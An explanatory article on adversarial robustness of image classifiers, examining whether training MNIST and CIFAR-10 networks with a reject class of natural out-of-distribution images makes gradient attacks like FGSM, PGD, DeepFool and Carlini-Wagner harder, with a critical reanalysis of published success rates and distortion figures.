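# Does training a classifier on natural out-of-distribution samples make gradient-based adversarial attacks harder to generate?

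## What are natural out-of-distribution samples, and what would make an attack "harder"?

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. A classifier for handwritten digits has ten classes, 0 to 9, and no way to answer "none of these", so it labels even a picture of the letter B as a digit, often with high confidence. An attacker can also use the classifier's gradients to change a picture of a digit slightly until the classifier gives a wrong answer. Abbasi and Gagné (2018), in *Out-distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that these two weaknesses are connected, and that a classifier that learns to reject unfamiliar pictures also becomes harder to attack.

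Their simplest case used MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 grey-scale images of handwritten digits. They added 10,000 printed letters from A to J, taken from the NotMNIST collection, to the training digits and gave all the letters one extra label, "dustbin". A network trained on digits alone assigned the letters to digit classes with an average confidence of about 86%. The network with the extra label classified 99.96% of the letters held back for testing as dustbin, and its accuracy on digits was 99.47%, compared with 99.50% for the network trained without letters.

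The digits here are in-distribution samples, meaning inputs from the task the classifier learns. The letters are natural out-of-distribution samples, meaning real, unaltered inputs from outside that task. Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling Over-generalization and Its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection*, ask that such samples differ from the task's inputs both semantically and statistically, and that they be realistic rather than synthetic. Adversarial images and blends of two digits can also be used to train a classifier to reject inputs, but they are not natural in this sense.

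Which samples count as out-of-distribution depends on the task, and deciding takes some judgement. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, Abbasi and Gagné took out-of-distribution images from the related set CIFAR-100. They first removed its vehicles and several groups of mammals, since labelling a vehicle for rejection would contradict CIFAR-10's automobile and truck classes.

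A naive classifier is trained only on task data, while an augmented classifier is also trained on samples labelled for rejection and has a reject class for them (called the dustbin in the 2018 papers).

### How a gradient attack works

For an input x, a neural network computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. The loss J(x, y) measures how badly the output fits the correct class y. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss, −log p(y|x), which is 0 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1 and about 2.3 when it gives that class a probability of 0.1.

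Training a network involves computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusting the weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓJ. This input gradient has one entry per pixel, which shows how fast the loss rises or falls as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker then changes the pixels to raise the loss. If the result still looks like the original to a person but the classifier mislabels it, it is an adversarial example.

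Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign attack, which takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

The attack moves every pixel by ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make to any pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why a small ε can be enough. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by εmn. With 784 pixels and m = 0.05, moving each pixel by only 0.2 raises the output by 7.84. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, the attack gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

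The targeted version lowers the loss for a class y′ of the attacker's choice, so the sign changes:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y')\big)$$

Abbasi and Gagné set y′ to the class that the network considered least likely for the image in question.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with a series of small ones:

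$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_k, y)\big)\big\}, \qquad k = 0, \dots, K-1$$

Here α is the step size and K is the number of steps. Clipping returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit, and keeps brightness within the valid range. Because the attack computes a new gradient after each step, it can follow a curved loss surface more closely than a single long step could. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 per step on a scale from 0 to 255. Their rule for K gives 10 steps when ε = 8, two more than a pixel needs to reach the limit.

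Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD), where clipping projects the image back onto the set of permitted images. They start it from a random point within the budget. The 2018 papers use the letters the other way round, with ε for the step and α for the budget.

Two other common attacks have no fixed perturbation budget and search for a small change that alters the label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) approximates the classifier by a linear function around the current image, takes the shortest step to the nearest class boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The method is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change.

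*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) instead minimises a single objective. *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) writes this objective as the squared size of the change plus a constant c times max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ), where the Z are logits and t is the target class. The second term keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds all the others by κ, so a larger κ requires a more confident misclassification.

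All these attacks need gradients, but the gradients can come from a network other than the target classifier. A white-box attack uses the target's parameters. In a transfer attack, which the 2018 papers call black-box, the attacker builds the adversarial image on a different network and tries it on the target. This often works because an image that misleads one network tends to mislead others trained for the same task.

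The same classifier's accuracy can differ greatly between the two settings. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of PGD. Its accuracy was 50.0% under the white-box attack and 64.2% when the adversarial images were generated on an independently trained copy. When they were generated on a copy trained only on ordinary photographs, accuracy was 86.0%, close to the 87.3% on unaltered images.

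Measured robustness also depends on the attack's settings. Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependable Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs) with Out-distribution Learning*, report that their naive digit classifier correctly classified 97% of transferred Carlini-Wagner images when the attack's confidence parameter κ was 0, but only 22.49% when κ was 20. Whether attacks become harder to generate is mainly a white-box question, because a transfer attacker never computes a gradient on the augmented classifier.

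### How large is a change?

Distortion is the size of the difference between the original input and the attacked one, and it depends on the norm used. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Suppose an attack changes each of the 784 pixels of a digit by 0.2. The L∞ norm of the change is 0.2, and the L2 norm is 0.2 × √784 = 5.6. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so changing every value by 0.03 gives an L∞ norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 1.66. Turning a single pixel of the digit from black to white gives 1 in both norms, which is the largest possible L∞ norm but a modest L2 norm.

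A third measure, the root-mean-square, divides the sum of squares by the number of values before taking the root. For the digit with 0.2 on every pixel it is 0.2 again, 28 times smaller than the L2 norm. Papers sometimes conflate the two. Carlini and Wagner describe L2 distance as "root-mean-square", but their formula doesn't divide by the number of values. Abbasi and Gagné label their distortions as L2, but their averages for digits are between 0.17 and 0.20 after steps of 0.2 per pixel, the size expected of a root-mean-square.

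### Three meanings of "harder"

Abbasi and Gagné counted how often white-box attacks succeeded within two iterations, and found lower rates for the augmented classifiers. In *Controlling Over-generalization*, Abbasi and colleagues argue that an attack may also need more steps or more distortion to get past the rejected regions. "Harder" can therefore mean a lower success rate within a fixed number of iterations, more steps, or more distortion, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

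A lower success rate means that fewer of the attacked inputs are misclassified at the same perturbation budget ε and number of steps K. This is the easiest of the three to measure, but the result holds only for the attack and settings tested.

A larger minimum distortion means that the nearest input that fools the classifier is further away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define robustness as the smallest L2 change that alters the label. For an augmented classifier, the new label must be a fooling class, meaning a task class other than the true one. A successful attack shows only that the minimum is no larger than the change it made. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robustness, as Carlini and Wagner point out, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. On one MNIST network, for example, DeepFool needed changes that averaged 0.2 of the image's L2 norm, while the fast gradient sign attack,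 with ε just large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, needed 1.0.

More iterations means the attack needs more gradient steps to succeed at a given ε and α. This takes more computing time, but a patient attacker can run the attack for longer. When Mądry and colleagues raised the number of PGD steps in attacks on their CIFAR-10 network from 7 to 20, with the budget and step size unchanged, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.8%. The additional errors were on images that already had adversarial versions within the budget, which the 7-step attack had missed.

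The claims overlap when the minimum distortion for an image exceeds ε, because no number of iterations will then produce a successful attack within that budget. Otherwise, one claim can be true while the other is false, as the invented figures below show. The figures describe PGD with steps of 0.02, and the distortion column gives the true minimum, which would be unknown for a real network.

| Invented classifier | Success rate at ε = 0.2, K = 20 | Median minimum distortion (L∞) | Median iterations in successful attacks |
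|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 90% | 0.10 | 8 |
| A | 50% | 0.10 | 8 |
| B | 90% | 0.15 | 8 |
| C | 90% | 0.10 | 16 |

With classifier A, the gradient steps enter the reject class on many images and stay there. Those images still have adversarial versions as close by as before, and an adaptive attack, one whose objective takes the defence into account, might find them. With B, the nearest adversarial inputs are further away, but most are still within the budget, and the attack reaches them by a straighter path than on the naive classifier. With C, the path doubles back and takes twice as many steps, which is still within the limit of K = 20.

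If the testers reported only success rates, they would single out A and miss B, the only one of the three with a wider margin of safety. If they had stopped at K = 10, C would have looked strong too, with a success rate below 50%.

### Correct, rejected and wrong answers

A naive classifier is either right or wrong about an attacked image, but an augmented classifier can also reject it. The augmented classifier's error rate is therefore 100% minus the percentages of correct answers and rejections. By this count, an attack on an augmented classifier succeeds only if the classifier gives a fooling class.

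Counting wrong answers instead of correct ones can reverse a comparison between classifiers. When Abbasi and Gagné transferred fast gradient sign images to their digit classifiers, the naive one classified 35.14% correctly and 64.86% incorrectly. (Their table prints the second figure as 65.86%, an error that Abbasi and colleagues correct in *Towards Dependable Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.) The augmented classifier got only 15.66% wrong because it rejected 65.19%, but it also classified fewer correctly, 19.15%.

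The augmented classifier therefore did about four times better on error rate but worse on robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that still get the right label. Under the targeted attack, robust accuracy fell from 19.99% to 1.17%, while the augmented classifier rejected 95.92% of the images and got 2.91% wrong.

Which count matters depends on what happens after a rejection. If a cheque-reading machine rejects a digit, the bank doesn't pay out the wrong sum, and a clerk can read the cheque instead. For the bank, a rejection is therefore close to a successful defence, as long as rejections are rare. But an attacker who can cause rejections at will can still overload the clerks or stop a particular customer's cheques from clearing. A car reading speed limits as it drives can't wait for a person to check, so it needs a safe default for when its classifier rejects a sign.

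A classifier can also reject images that no one has attacked. In *Controlling Over-generalization*, the CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outside photographs rejected 5.69% of the ordinary test images, classified 88.58% correctly, and misclassified 5.73%. The naive classifier classified 90.53% correctly and misclassified 9.47%.

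## Why might rejecting unfamiliar images obstruct a gradient attack?

A naive classifier has to label every possible input. For a digit classifier, those inputs fill a cube with 784 dimensions, one per pixel, and handwritten digits take up a tiny part of it. Training determines the labels near the digits but leaves them largely arbitrary elsewhere. Abbasi and Gagné call this over-generalisation and suggest that it partly explains adversarial examples.

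The ten digit classes fill the whole cube, so they border directly on one another, and some borders run very close to real digits. Adversarial examples lie just across these borders, in fooling regions. If the network also learns to put outside images in a reject class, that class takes over some of the space. Where it lies between a digit and the nearest fooling region, an attack has to go through or around it, which Abbasi and colleagues expect could require more steps or distortion.

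Only the final image counts, so passing through the reject region does no harm to the attack in itself. The trouble is that the gradient may keep the attack there. Written in terms of the logits Z and the probabilities p, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x J(x, y) = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \,\nabla_x (Z_j - Z_y)$$

The sum covers every class except the true one, including the reject class, and weights each class by its current probability. Suppose an augmented classifier gives a digit's true class 90%, the reject class 9%, and the other nine digits 1% between them. The reject class then has nine times the weight of the other nine digits combined, so the next step mostly raises the reject logit. As the reject probability grows, later steps tend to push the image deeper into the reject region.

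A standard untargeted attack would then fail more often, though an adaptive attack could remove the pull by changing the objective.

### How confident are classifiers on unfamiliar images?

Besides the digit network's 86% average confidence on printed letters, Abbasi and Gagné report about 91% for a CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-100 images.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports lower confidence, using a different architecture trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that reduces overconfidence. Its CIFAR-10 network averaged 76.4% confidence on CIFAR-100, compared with 94.9% on CIFAR-10's own test images. Its digit network averaged 82.1% on handwritten letters, 65.4% on pictures of clothing and 46.3% on smoothed noise. These averages are all well above the 10% that an even split between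 ten classes would give, but they vary a lot with the kind of image.

Hein and colleagues also proved that high confidence is almost unavoidable far enough from the data. Their theorem covers ReLU networks, whose hidden units output either zero or their input, whichever is larger. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If all the pixels of an image x are multiplied by a growing factor t, the input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the logit of class k is

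$$Z_k(tx) = t\,\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. The class with the largest ⟨v_k, x⟩ pulls ahead by a margin that grows with t, and its softmax probability approaches 1. This happens for almost every x, as long as no two classes share the same v in a region.

Pixel values can't grow without limit, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tried the construction on random noise, scaling it up until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for the digit network and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network. After they brought the pixels back into the valid range, the digit network was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of the images, and the CIFAR-10 network on 99.9%.

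They add that a reject option would not help. But the theorem doesn't determine which class scores highest, so if the reject class is one of the outputs, it could score highest. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, make this point and test it with two clusters of points in a plane. They trained a network to reject points just outside the clusters, and it also rejected test points much further away. They could not prove that training always has this result. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) proves that when a classifier is combined with a separate network that distinguishes task inputs from outside ones, the combined model's confidence falls with distance from the data.

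These results concern inputs far from the data, while an attack on a digit searches the space right next to it.

### What can pictures of the decision regions show?

Abbasi and colleagues illustrate their argument with the "two moons", points that form two interlocking crescents in a plane. A small naive network assigns every part of the plane to one crescent or the other. When the points labelled for rejection are spread evenly around both crescents, the reject class surrounds the crescents and covers most of the empty space. When those points form a compact group beside one crescent, most of the over-generalisation remains.

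In another panel, the rejected points lie along the border between the crescents. These points barely reduce over-generalisation, but Abbasi and colleagues expect them to make attacks harder by putting a reject region between the classes. Even in this illustration, then, covering the empty space and blocking an attack's path are separate effects. Abbasi and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of sample.

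*Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces* (Roos, 2020) uses images of three pixels, so the whole input space is a cube that can be drawn. The task is to tell whether brightness ramps up or down across two neighbouring pixels. A conventionally trained network assigns the whole cube to these two classes, and the border between them passes close to real samples. Roos then replaced half the training samples with uniform noise labelled "null", the reject class. The two ramp classes shrank to small volumes around the real ramps, leaving almost no room for an adversarial image that still looked like the original.

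The plane and cube examples show that the mechanism can work if the rejected samples cover the space. This is easy in three dimensions, where a grid with ten points along each axis has 1,000 points. For a digit image, the same grid would have 10^784 points. Roos's networks for real digits were each trained on about 600,000 null samples, so their behaviour in almost all of the space depended on how they generalised from those samples.

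Abbasi and Gagné also plotted features from networks trained on real images. They took the output of the last convolution layer, which the network uses to compute its answer, and reduced it to the three directions with the most variation using principal component analysis. Attacked digits mix with ordinary ones in the naive network's plot, but many are separate in the augmented network's plot, even though its training included no attacked images.

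This kind of projection can only bring points closer together, so a gap in the plot is a real gap in the features, but an overlap may come from the dimensions left out. The size of the gap also doesn't measure how much an attacker has to change an image, since a small change to the pixels can move the features a long way. The attacked images came from another network, so no one had optimised them to cross this gap.

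Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, avoided the projection by using a network with only two features before its output. They trained it on digits, with handwritten letters as a background class, then showed it characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Most fell in the background region, but many overlapped the digits, and some of these were classified as digits with high probability. Two features leave little room to keep classes apart, so a larger network might do better, but the plot shows that a reject class can miss even natural images similar to the letters it was trained on.

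The "church window" plots in Abbasi and colleagues' paper come closest to showing what an attacker faces. Each plot is a flat slice through the input space around one image. The horizontal axis follows an attack direction, the vertical axis follows a random perpendicular direction, and colours mark the class assigned to each point. The augmented network's plots have the reject class in the regions where the naive network's have fooling classes.

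However, each slice covers only two of a digit's 784 dimensions, and the attack direction comes from the naive network. The slices therefore show that the reject class blocks a route that worked on the naive network. A white-box attacker would compute a new direction from the augmented network, and that direction may lie outside all the slices.

### Does rejecting distant images protect the space near a digit?

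A line through the input space might run from a handwritten 3 at position 0 to a printed letter at position 10. The naive classifier labels everything beyond 0.5 as an 8. An augmented classifier that has learned to reject the letter could start rejecting at 0.5 or at 9, and both would fit these two training samples. Starting at 0.5 would eliminate the region between the two images that is mislabeled as an 8, but if rejection starts at 9, an attack that stops just past 0.5 would work as before.

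Images of uniform noise are far from real digits. Most pixels in a digit are close to black or white, so a noise image is about √(784/3) ≈ 16 away from it in L2 norm, compared with 5.6 for a change of 0.2 to every pixel. When Roos trained networks on real digits with only noise as null samples, they resisted fast gradient sign images only slightly better than the baseline networks he had used to generate those images. Adding averages of two different digits, which lie between the classes, helped much more.

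Training on natural images left a similar gap in Abbasi and colleagues' transfer attacks. The digit network trained with letters rejected nearly all new letters and about two-thirds of the fast gradient sign images. It rejected only 23.20% of images from the iterative version and 4.72% of those from DeepFool, which looks for a small change. It misclassified 83.83% of the DeepFool images, while the naive network misclassified 98.11%.

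On digits, the rejection rate fell as the attacks made smaller changes to the images, as one would expect if the network mainly rejects images that have been changed a lot. The CIFAR-10 network trained with CIFAR-100 images fits this pattern less well. It rejected 33.20% of DeepFool images, nearly as many as the 36.81% for fast gradient sign, even though DeepFool makes smaller changes, so the size of the change can't fully explain the rejections.

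A network can also learn to reject natural out-of-distribution images without learning to reject adversarial ones, and vice versa. A CIFAR-10 network trained to reject photographs of house numbers rejected 99.94% of new ones but none of the fast gradient sign images. Another, trained to reject images from the iterative attack, rejected every fast gradient sign image but only 0.82% of CIFAR-100 photographs. The separation was weaker on MNIST, where the network trained to reject attacked digits also rejected 80.75% of the letters.

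Learning to reject unfamiliar images may still carry over to attacked images, because a network uses the same features for all its inputs. Features that mark a letter as "not a digit" may also respond to the patterns an attack adds. Hein and colleagues found both a failure and a partial success with a related method. They trained networks to give noise images equal class probabilities instead of assigning them to a reject class. Their CIFAR-10 network then had the minimum possible confidence, 10%, on new noise images. An attack that changed each pixel of the noise by up to 0.3 brought the confidence back to 98.5%, and the network's confidence on attacked photographs was 100%.

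They then trained a network on the worst case they could find around each noise image. Its average confidence on attacked photographs was 63.3%, although it had not been trained on any. They describe this improvement as somewhat unexpected, because attacked photographs are so close to the originals. The improvement was of limited use for detection, since a randomly chosen ordinary photograph received higher confidence than a randomly chosen attacked one only about 51% of the time.

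### Reject class or equal probabilities?

Training a network to spread its probability evenly over the task classes is the main alternative to a reject class. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, do this with large collections of real images. For a task with k classes, they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\big[-\log p(y|x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outside}}\Big[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log p(c|x')\Big]$$

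with λ = 0.5 in their image experiments. The added term is smallest when every class has probability 1/k. A detector can then flag any input whose highest class probability is below a threshold.

Researchers disagree on which method detects outside images better. Hendrycks and colleagues found reject classes less competitive. Dhamija and colleagues also prefer training for equal probabilities, because a reject class forces all unfamiliar inputs into one region of the feature space, even those that resemble a known class. In Vernekar and colleagues' two-dimensional tests, the reject class did better when the outside samples lay close around the task data, since the network trained for equal probabilities became highly confident again farther from that data. When the outside samples filled the whole test area, neither method was clearly better. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*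 (2022) finds that both methods combine the same information, namely how likely the input is to belong to the task and which class it would have if it did.

A network trained to give equal probabilities on unfamiliar images still has only the task classes, so without a confidence threshold it has no separate rejection region where an attack could end up and fail. If an attacked image of a 3 gets 11% for "8" and less for every other digit, the network classifies it as an 8 and the attack succeeds. A threshold would flag that image, and the attacker would then need a wrong answer with high confidence.

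Rejection also changes how the loss behaves. Where a classifier gives ten classes equal probabilities, the loss is about 2.3, and an attack that maximises the loss can still raise it by moving to an image for which a wrong class dominates. Inside a reject region, the loss can rise far above 2.3 while the answer remains "reject", because the true class's probability can keep falling towards zero.

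## How much harder were attacks in the direct experiments?

Testing whether an augmented classifier is harder to attack with gradients requires a white-box attack, which uses the classifier's own gradients. Abbasi and Gagné ran such attacks in February 2018, in the group's only experiment with published figures for both success rates and distortion. Abbasi and colleagues tested only transfer attacks in April, then returned to white-box attacks in August but measured how often the attacks reached the reject class. Abbasi's doctoral thesis, *Toward Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2020), added success rates for more kinds of attack.

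### How often did two steps succeed?

For digits, Abbasi and Gagné used a small network. Its three convolution layers slide 32, 32 and 64 learned filters over the image, and one fully connected layer computes the class scores. For CIFAR-10 photographs, they used VGG-16, a standard network with 13 convolution layers and three fully connected ones. They trained a naive and an augmented version of each network.

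The augmented digit classifier was trained on MNIST's 60,000 training digits and the 10,000 printed letters. The augmented photograph classifier was trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and 30,000 of the filtered CIFAR-100 images, so its reject class had six times as many examples as each of the ten task classes. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by about two percentage points, while accuracy on digits hardly changed. The augmented photograph classifier rejected 95.36% of the CIFAR-100 images held back for testing.

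They then attacked all four networks with the fast gradient sign method and its targeted version, taking two steps instead of the usual one to raise the success rate. With pixel values from 0 to 1, each step changed a pixel by 0.2 for digits and 0.03 for photographs. They mention no overall cap, so a pixel could move by up to 0.4 in a digit and 0.06 in a photograph. A change of 0.4 is large enough to turn a black pixel mid-grey, and 0.06 is about 15 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

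The targeted attack pushed each image toward its least likely class. For a clear digit, that could well be the reject class, so Abbasi and Gagné ruled it out as a target. The untargeted attack has no target to restrict, so they instead disregarded any attacked image that the classifier assigned to the reject class.

| Images | Attack | Success on naive classifier | Success on augmented classifier | Difference (percentage points) |
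|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Untargeted | 91.91% | 37.39% | 54.5 |
| MNIST digits | Targeted | 94.48% | 35.76% | 58.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Untargeted | 89.18% | 49.28% | 39.9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Targeted | 86.86% | 58.93% | 27.9 |

The differences are far too large to be due to the choice of test images. Even with 1,000 attacked images, chance would move a success rate by about three percentage points either way, and each test set has 10,000 images. For these networks, this attack became less likely to succeed within two steps.

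The targeted results help narrow down why augmented classifiers resisted attack. An untargeted attack can raise the loss by moving an image into the reject class, but a targeted attack pushes the image towards one fooling class and away from all the others, including the reject class. If augmented classifiers resisted attack only because the loss pulls images towards the reject class, they should have hindered targeted attacks much less than untargeted ones.

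They did lose less on photographs, 28 points compared with 40, but they lost slightly more on digits, so something else must have stopped many of the targeted attacks on digits. The reject region may have been in their path, as the proposed mechanism predicts, or the steps may have been so long that the attack overshot the fooling class. An attack with only two steps has little chance to correct an overshoot.

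It's also unclear why the training helped more with digits than with photographs. The digit attack used steps nearly seven times as large, so it moved images further from the training data, where rejection is more likely. But the two experiments also differed in their networks, their outside images and the proportion of those images, any of which could have contributed.

### What do the distortion figures measure?

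The average distortions that Abbasi and Gagné label as L2 norms are too small for that measure. Changing one pixel of a digit by 0.2 gives an L2 norm of 0.2, which is more than any of their averages for digits. For photographs, an L2 norm of 0.034 would allow a full step on only one of the 3,072 colour values.

The averages fit a root-mean-square much better, since a full step on every pixel would give 0.2 for digits and 0.03 for photographs. The averages for photographs are slightly above 0.03, which would make sense if most attacks succeeded after one step and a few needed a second. Those for digits are slightly below 0.2, possibly because black background pixels can't get any darker, although Abbasi and Gagné don't say whether they clipped the images to the valid range.

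Other papers from the period used the same measure. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which Abbasi and Gagné cite, reports distortion as a pixel-level average. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), from the same month as their paper, reports L2 distance as a root-mean-square over pixels and describes this as the practice in earlier work. *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification* (2020) also uses it.

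The root-mean-square interpretation is an inference, and an average of the absolute changes would fit about as well. If the values are root-mean-square, multiplying them by 28 for digits and by 55.4 for photographs gives the true L2 norms.

| Images | Attack | Printed average, naive | Printed average, augmented | Inferred L2 norm, naive | Inferred L2 norm, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Untargeted | 0.187 | 0.173 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
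| MNIST digits | Targeted | 0.170 | 0.195 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Untargeted | 0.034 | 0.035 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Targeted | 0.034 | 0.036 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

On either reading, the averages barely distinguish the two kinds of classifier. For digits, the augmented classifier's average is 15% higher for targeted attacks but 7% lower for untargeted ones. For photographs, it is higher by 0.001 and 0.002, and the averages are reported to only three decimal places.

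This is partly because the attack's step size fixes the distortion in advance, at about one step if the first step works and up to two if the second does. Whether a fooling region begins after a change of 0.05 per pixel or 0.19, the resulting distortion is about 0.2, provided the region extends that far. Detecting a difference in the minimum distortion would require an attack that searches for the smallest change that works, as DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack do.

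The averages for photographs suggest that successful attacks on the augmented network needed a second step a little more often. This is only a rough indication, because Abbasi and Gagné don't report how many steps the attacks took. If each attack stopped as soon as it succeeded, and every second step moved all the pixels in the same direction as the first, an average of 0.034 would mean that about 13% of the successful attacks needed a second step, and the augmented network's average of 0.036 would mean 20%. The shares would be higher if the second step reversed direction on some pixels.

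### Which images does the average leave out?

The distortion averages appear to include only successful attacks. If so, for untargeted attacks on digits, the naive average covers about 92% of the attacked images and the augmented average about 37%. Those 37% are probably the images that were easiest to attack, and the average probably excludes the images that had become harder.

This selection can make the average fall even when attacks need more distortion. Suppose five digits need changes of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18 to fool a naive classifier, and the attack can make changes of up to 0.20. All five attacks succeed, with an average distortion of 0.14. On an augmented classifier, suppose the first two digits need the same changes, but the other three need 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50. Only the first two attacks succeed, so the average distortion falls to 0.11, even though no digit became easier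 to attack and three became much harder.

The same problem occurs in defences without a reject class. *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gives no distortion value where the success rate was 0%, because there were no successful images to measure. Where attacks succeeded, the median distortion was about the same with and without the defence.

An average over successful attacks is easier to interpret when the attack eventually succeeds against both classifiers. *VectorDefense* (2018) describes such a case, with a defence that converts images to vector graphics before classifying them. The attack succeeded after 50 steps, with an average L2 distortion of 5.30 with the defence and 2.97 without it. Abbasi and Gagné's attack failed on most of the digits against the augmented classifier, so their averages don't allow the same comparison.

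One way to include the failures is to use the median. If all the attacked images are ranked by the distortion the attack needed, the failures come last because they needed more than it could deliver. The middle image is therefore a failure when fewer than half of the attacks succeed. On the naive classifiers, every attack succeeded on more than half of the images. On the augmented classifiers, both attacks on digits succeeded on fewer than half, as did the untargeted attack on photographs, though it fell short by less than one percentage point. The targeted attack on photographs still succeeded on more than half.

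In three of the four comparisons, this attack no longer succeeded on the median image. That image's nearest adversarial version may still be as close as before, because each failed attack tried only two altered versions of the image. The first was a full step away from the original, so the attack would have missed a region of adversarial images that ended before that point or lay in a slightly different direction.

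### What do the success rates leave open?

Abbasi and Gagné disregarded untargeted attacks that ended in the reject class, but it isn't clear how this affected the percentages. The natural reading is that they counted those attacks as failures, so 37.39% of all the attacked digits fooled the augmented classifier. If they instead removed those attacks from the total, 37.39% would be the success rate among the images that the classifier didn't reject, and the defence would be stronger than the table suggests. For example, if half of the attacked digits had ended in the reject class, the success rate over all of them would be 18.7%.

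It is also unclear whether the targeted attack counted as successful only when it reached its chosen target or when it reached any fooling class. On the naive digit classifier, the targeted attack succeeded slightly more often than the untargeted one (94.48% versus 91.91%). That would be surprising if the targeted attack had to reach the least likely digit, since the untargeted attack could end in any of nine wrong digits. Accepting any fooling class therefore seems the more plausible definition, but the figures don't establish which one was used.

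Mistakes and rejections on unaltered images could explain a few points of the difference on photographs, but not 28 or 40. The naive network misclassified 9.47% of the unaltered test photographs, and Abbasi and Gagné don't say that they left these out. The augmented network rejected some unaltered photographs, which could have counted as failed attacks. In the August paper, a network with the same accuracy rejected 5.69% of them. This hardly matters on digits, because both networks were over 99% accurate.

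More seriously, the table gives one result for each kind of classifier and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Two networks with the same design and data can end up with different decision regions because training starts from random weights. Training several naive and several augmented networks would have shown how much difference to expect from retraining alone. All four comparisons differ in the same direction, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the two attacks on each pair of networks are not independent tests.

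The experiments also lack a control that separates the effect of the outside images' content from the effects of other changes to training. The augmented networks had an extra output and were trained on up to 60% more images. Training a network with the same number of noise images in its reject class would have provided a useful comparison. If that network had resisted white-box attacks equally well, the benefit would not have depended on using natural images.

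Abbasi and Gagné write that more iterations can raise the success rates but also make the perturbations larger. They give no figures, so their results don't show how many steps an attacker would need to reach 90% on the augmented classifier, or whether this attack would ever reach that rate.

### How often did attacks meet the reject class?

The August 2018 paper comes closer to testing the proposed mechanism. Abbasi and colleagues moved correctly classified test images in the directions chosen by several attacks and recorded how often the images reached the reject class or a fooling class. They used the fast gradient sign attack, its targeted and iterative versions, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack with the settings from their transfer tests. The iterative version took 20 steps of 0.02 within a budget of 0.2 for digits, and 20 steps of 0.003 within a budget of 0.03 for photographs.

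On the augmented networks, the attack directions reached the reject class more often than a fooling class. This is consistent with the reject class having taken over regions that attacks usually pass through. Unlike in the "church window" plots, the directions came from the augmented network itself.

Abbasi and colleagues also checked whether the augmented networks were putting every altered test image in the reject class. They blended each image with its nearest neighbour from the same class, with the neighbour's share between 10% and 50%. A handwritten 3, for example, became a mixture of two similar 3s. The networks mostly kept these blends in the correct class rather than rejecting them.

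An attack that meets the reject class can still succeed. It might enter the reject region after a change of 0.05 and reach a fooling class after 0.10, no further than on the naive network. Another attack might stay in the reject region until it runs out of steps. Distinguishing these two attacks requires the order of the classes and the final label as well as a count of encounters.

For untargeted attacks, the count also combines two kinds of case. In some, the reject region lies between the image and a class that would fool the classifier. In others, the loss leads the attack into the reject region even though it could have reached such a class another way.

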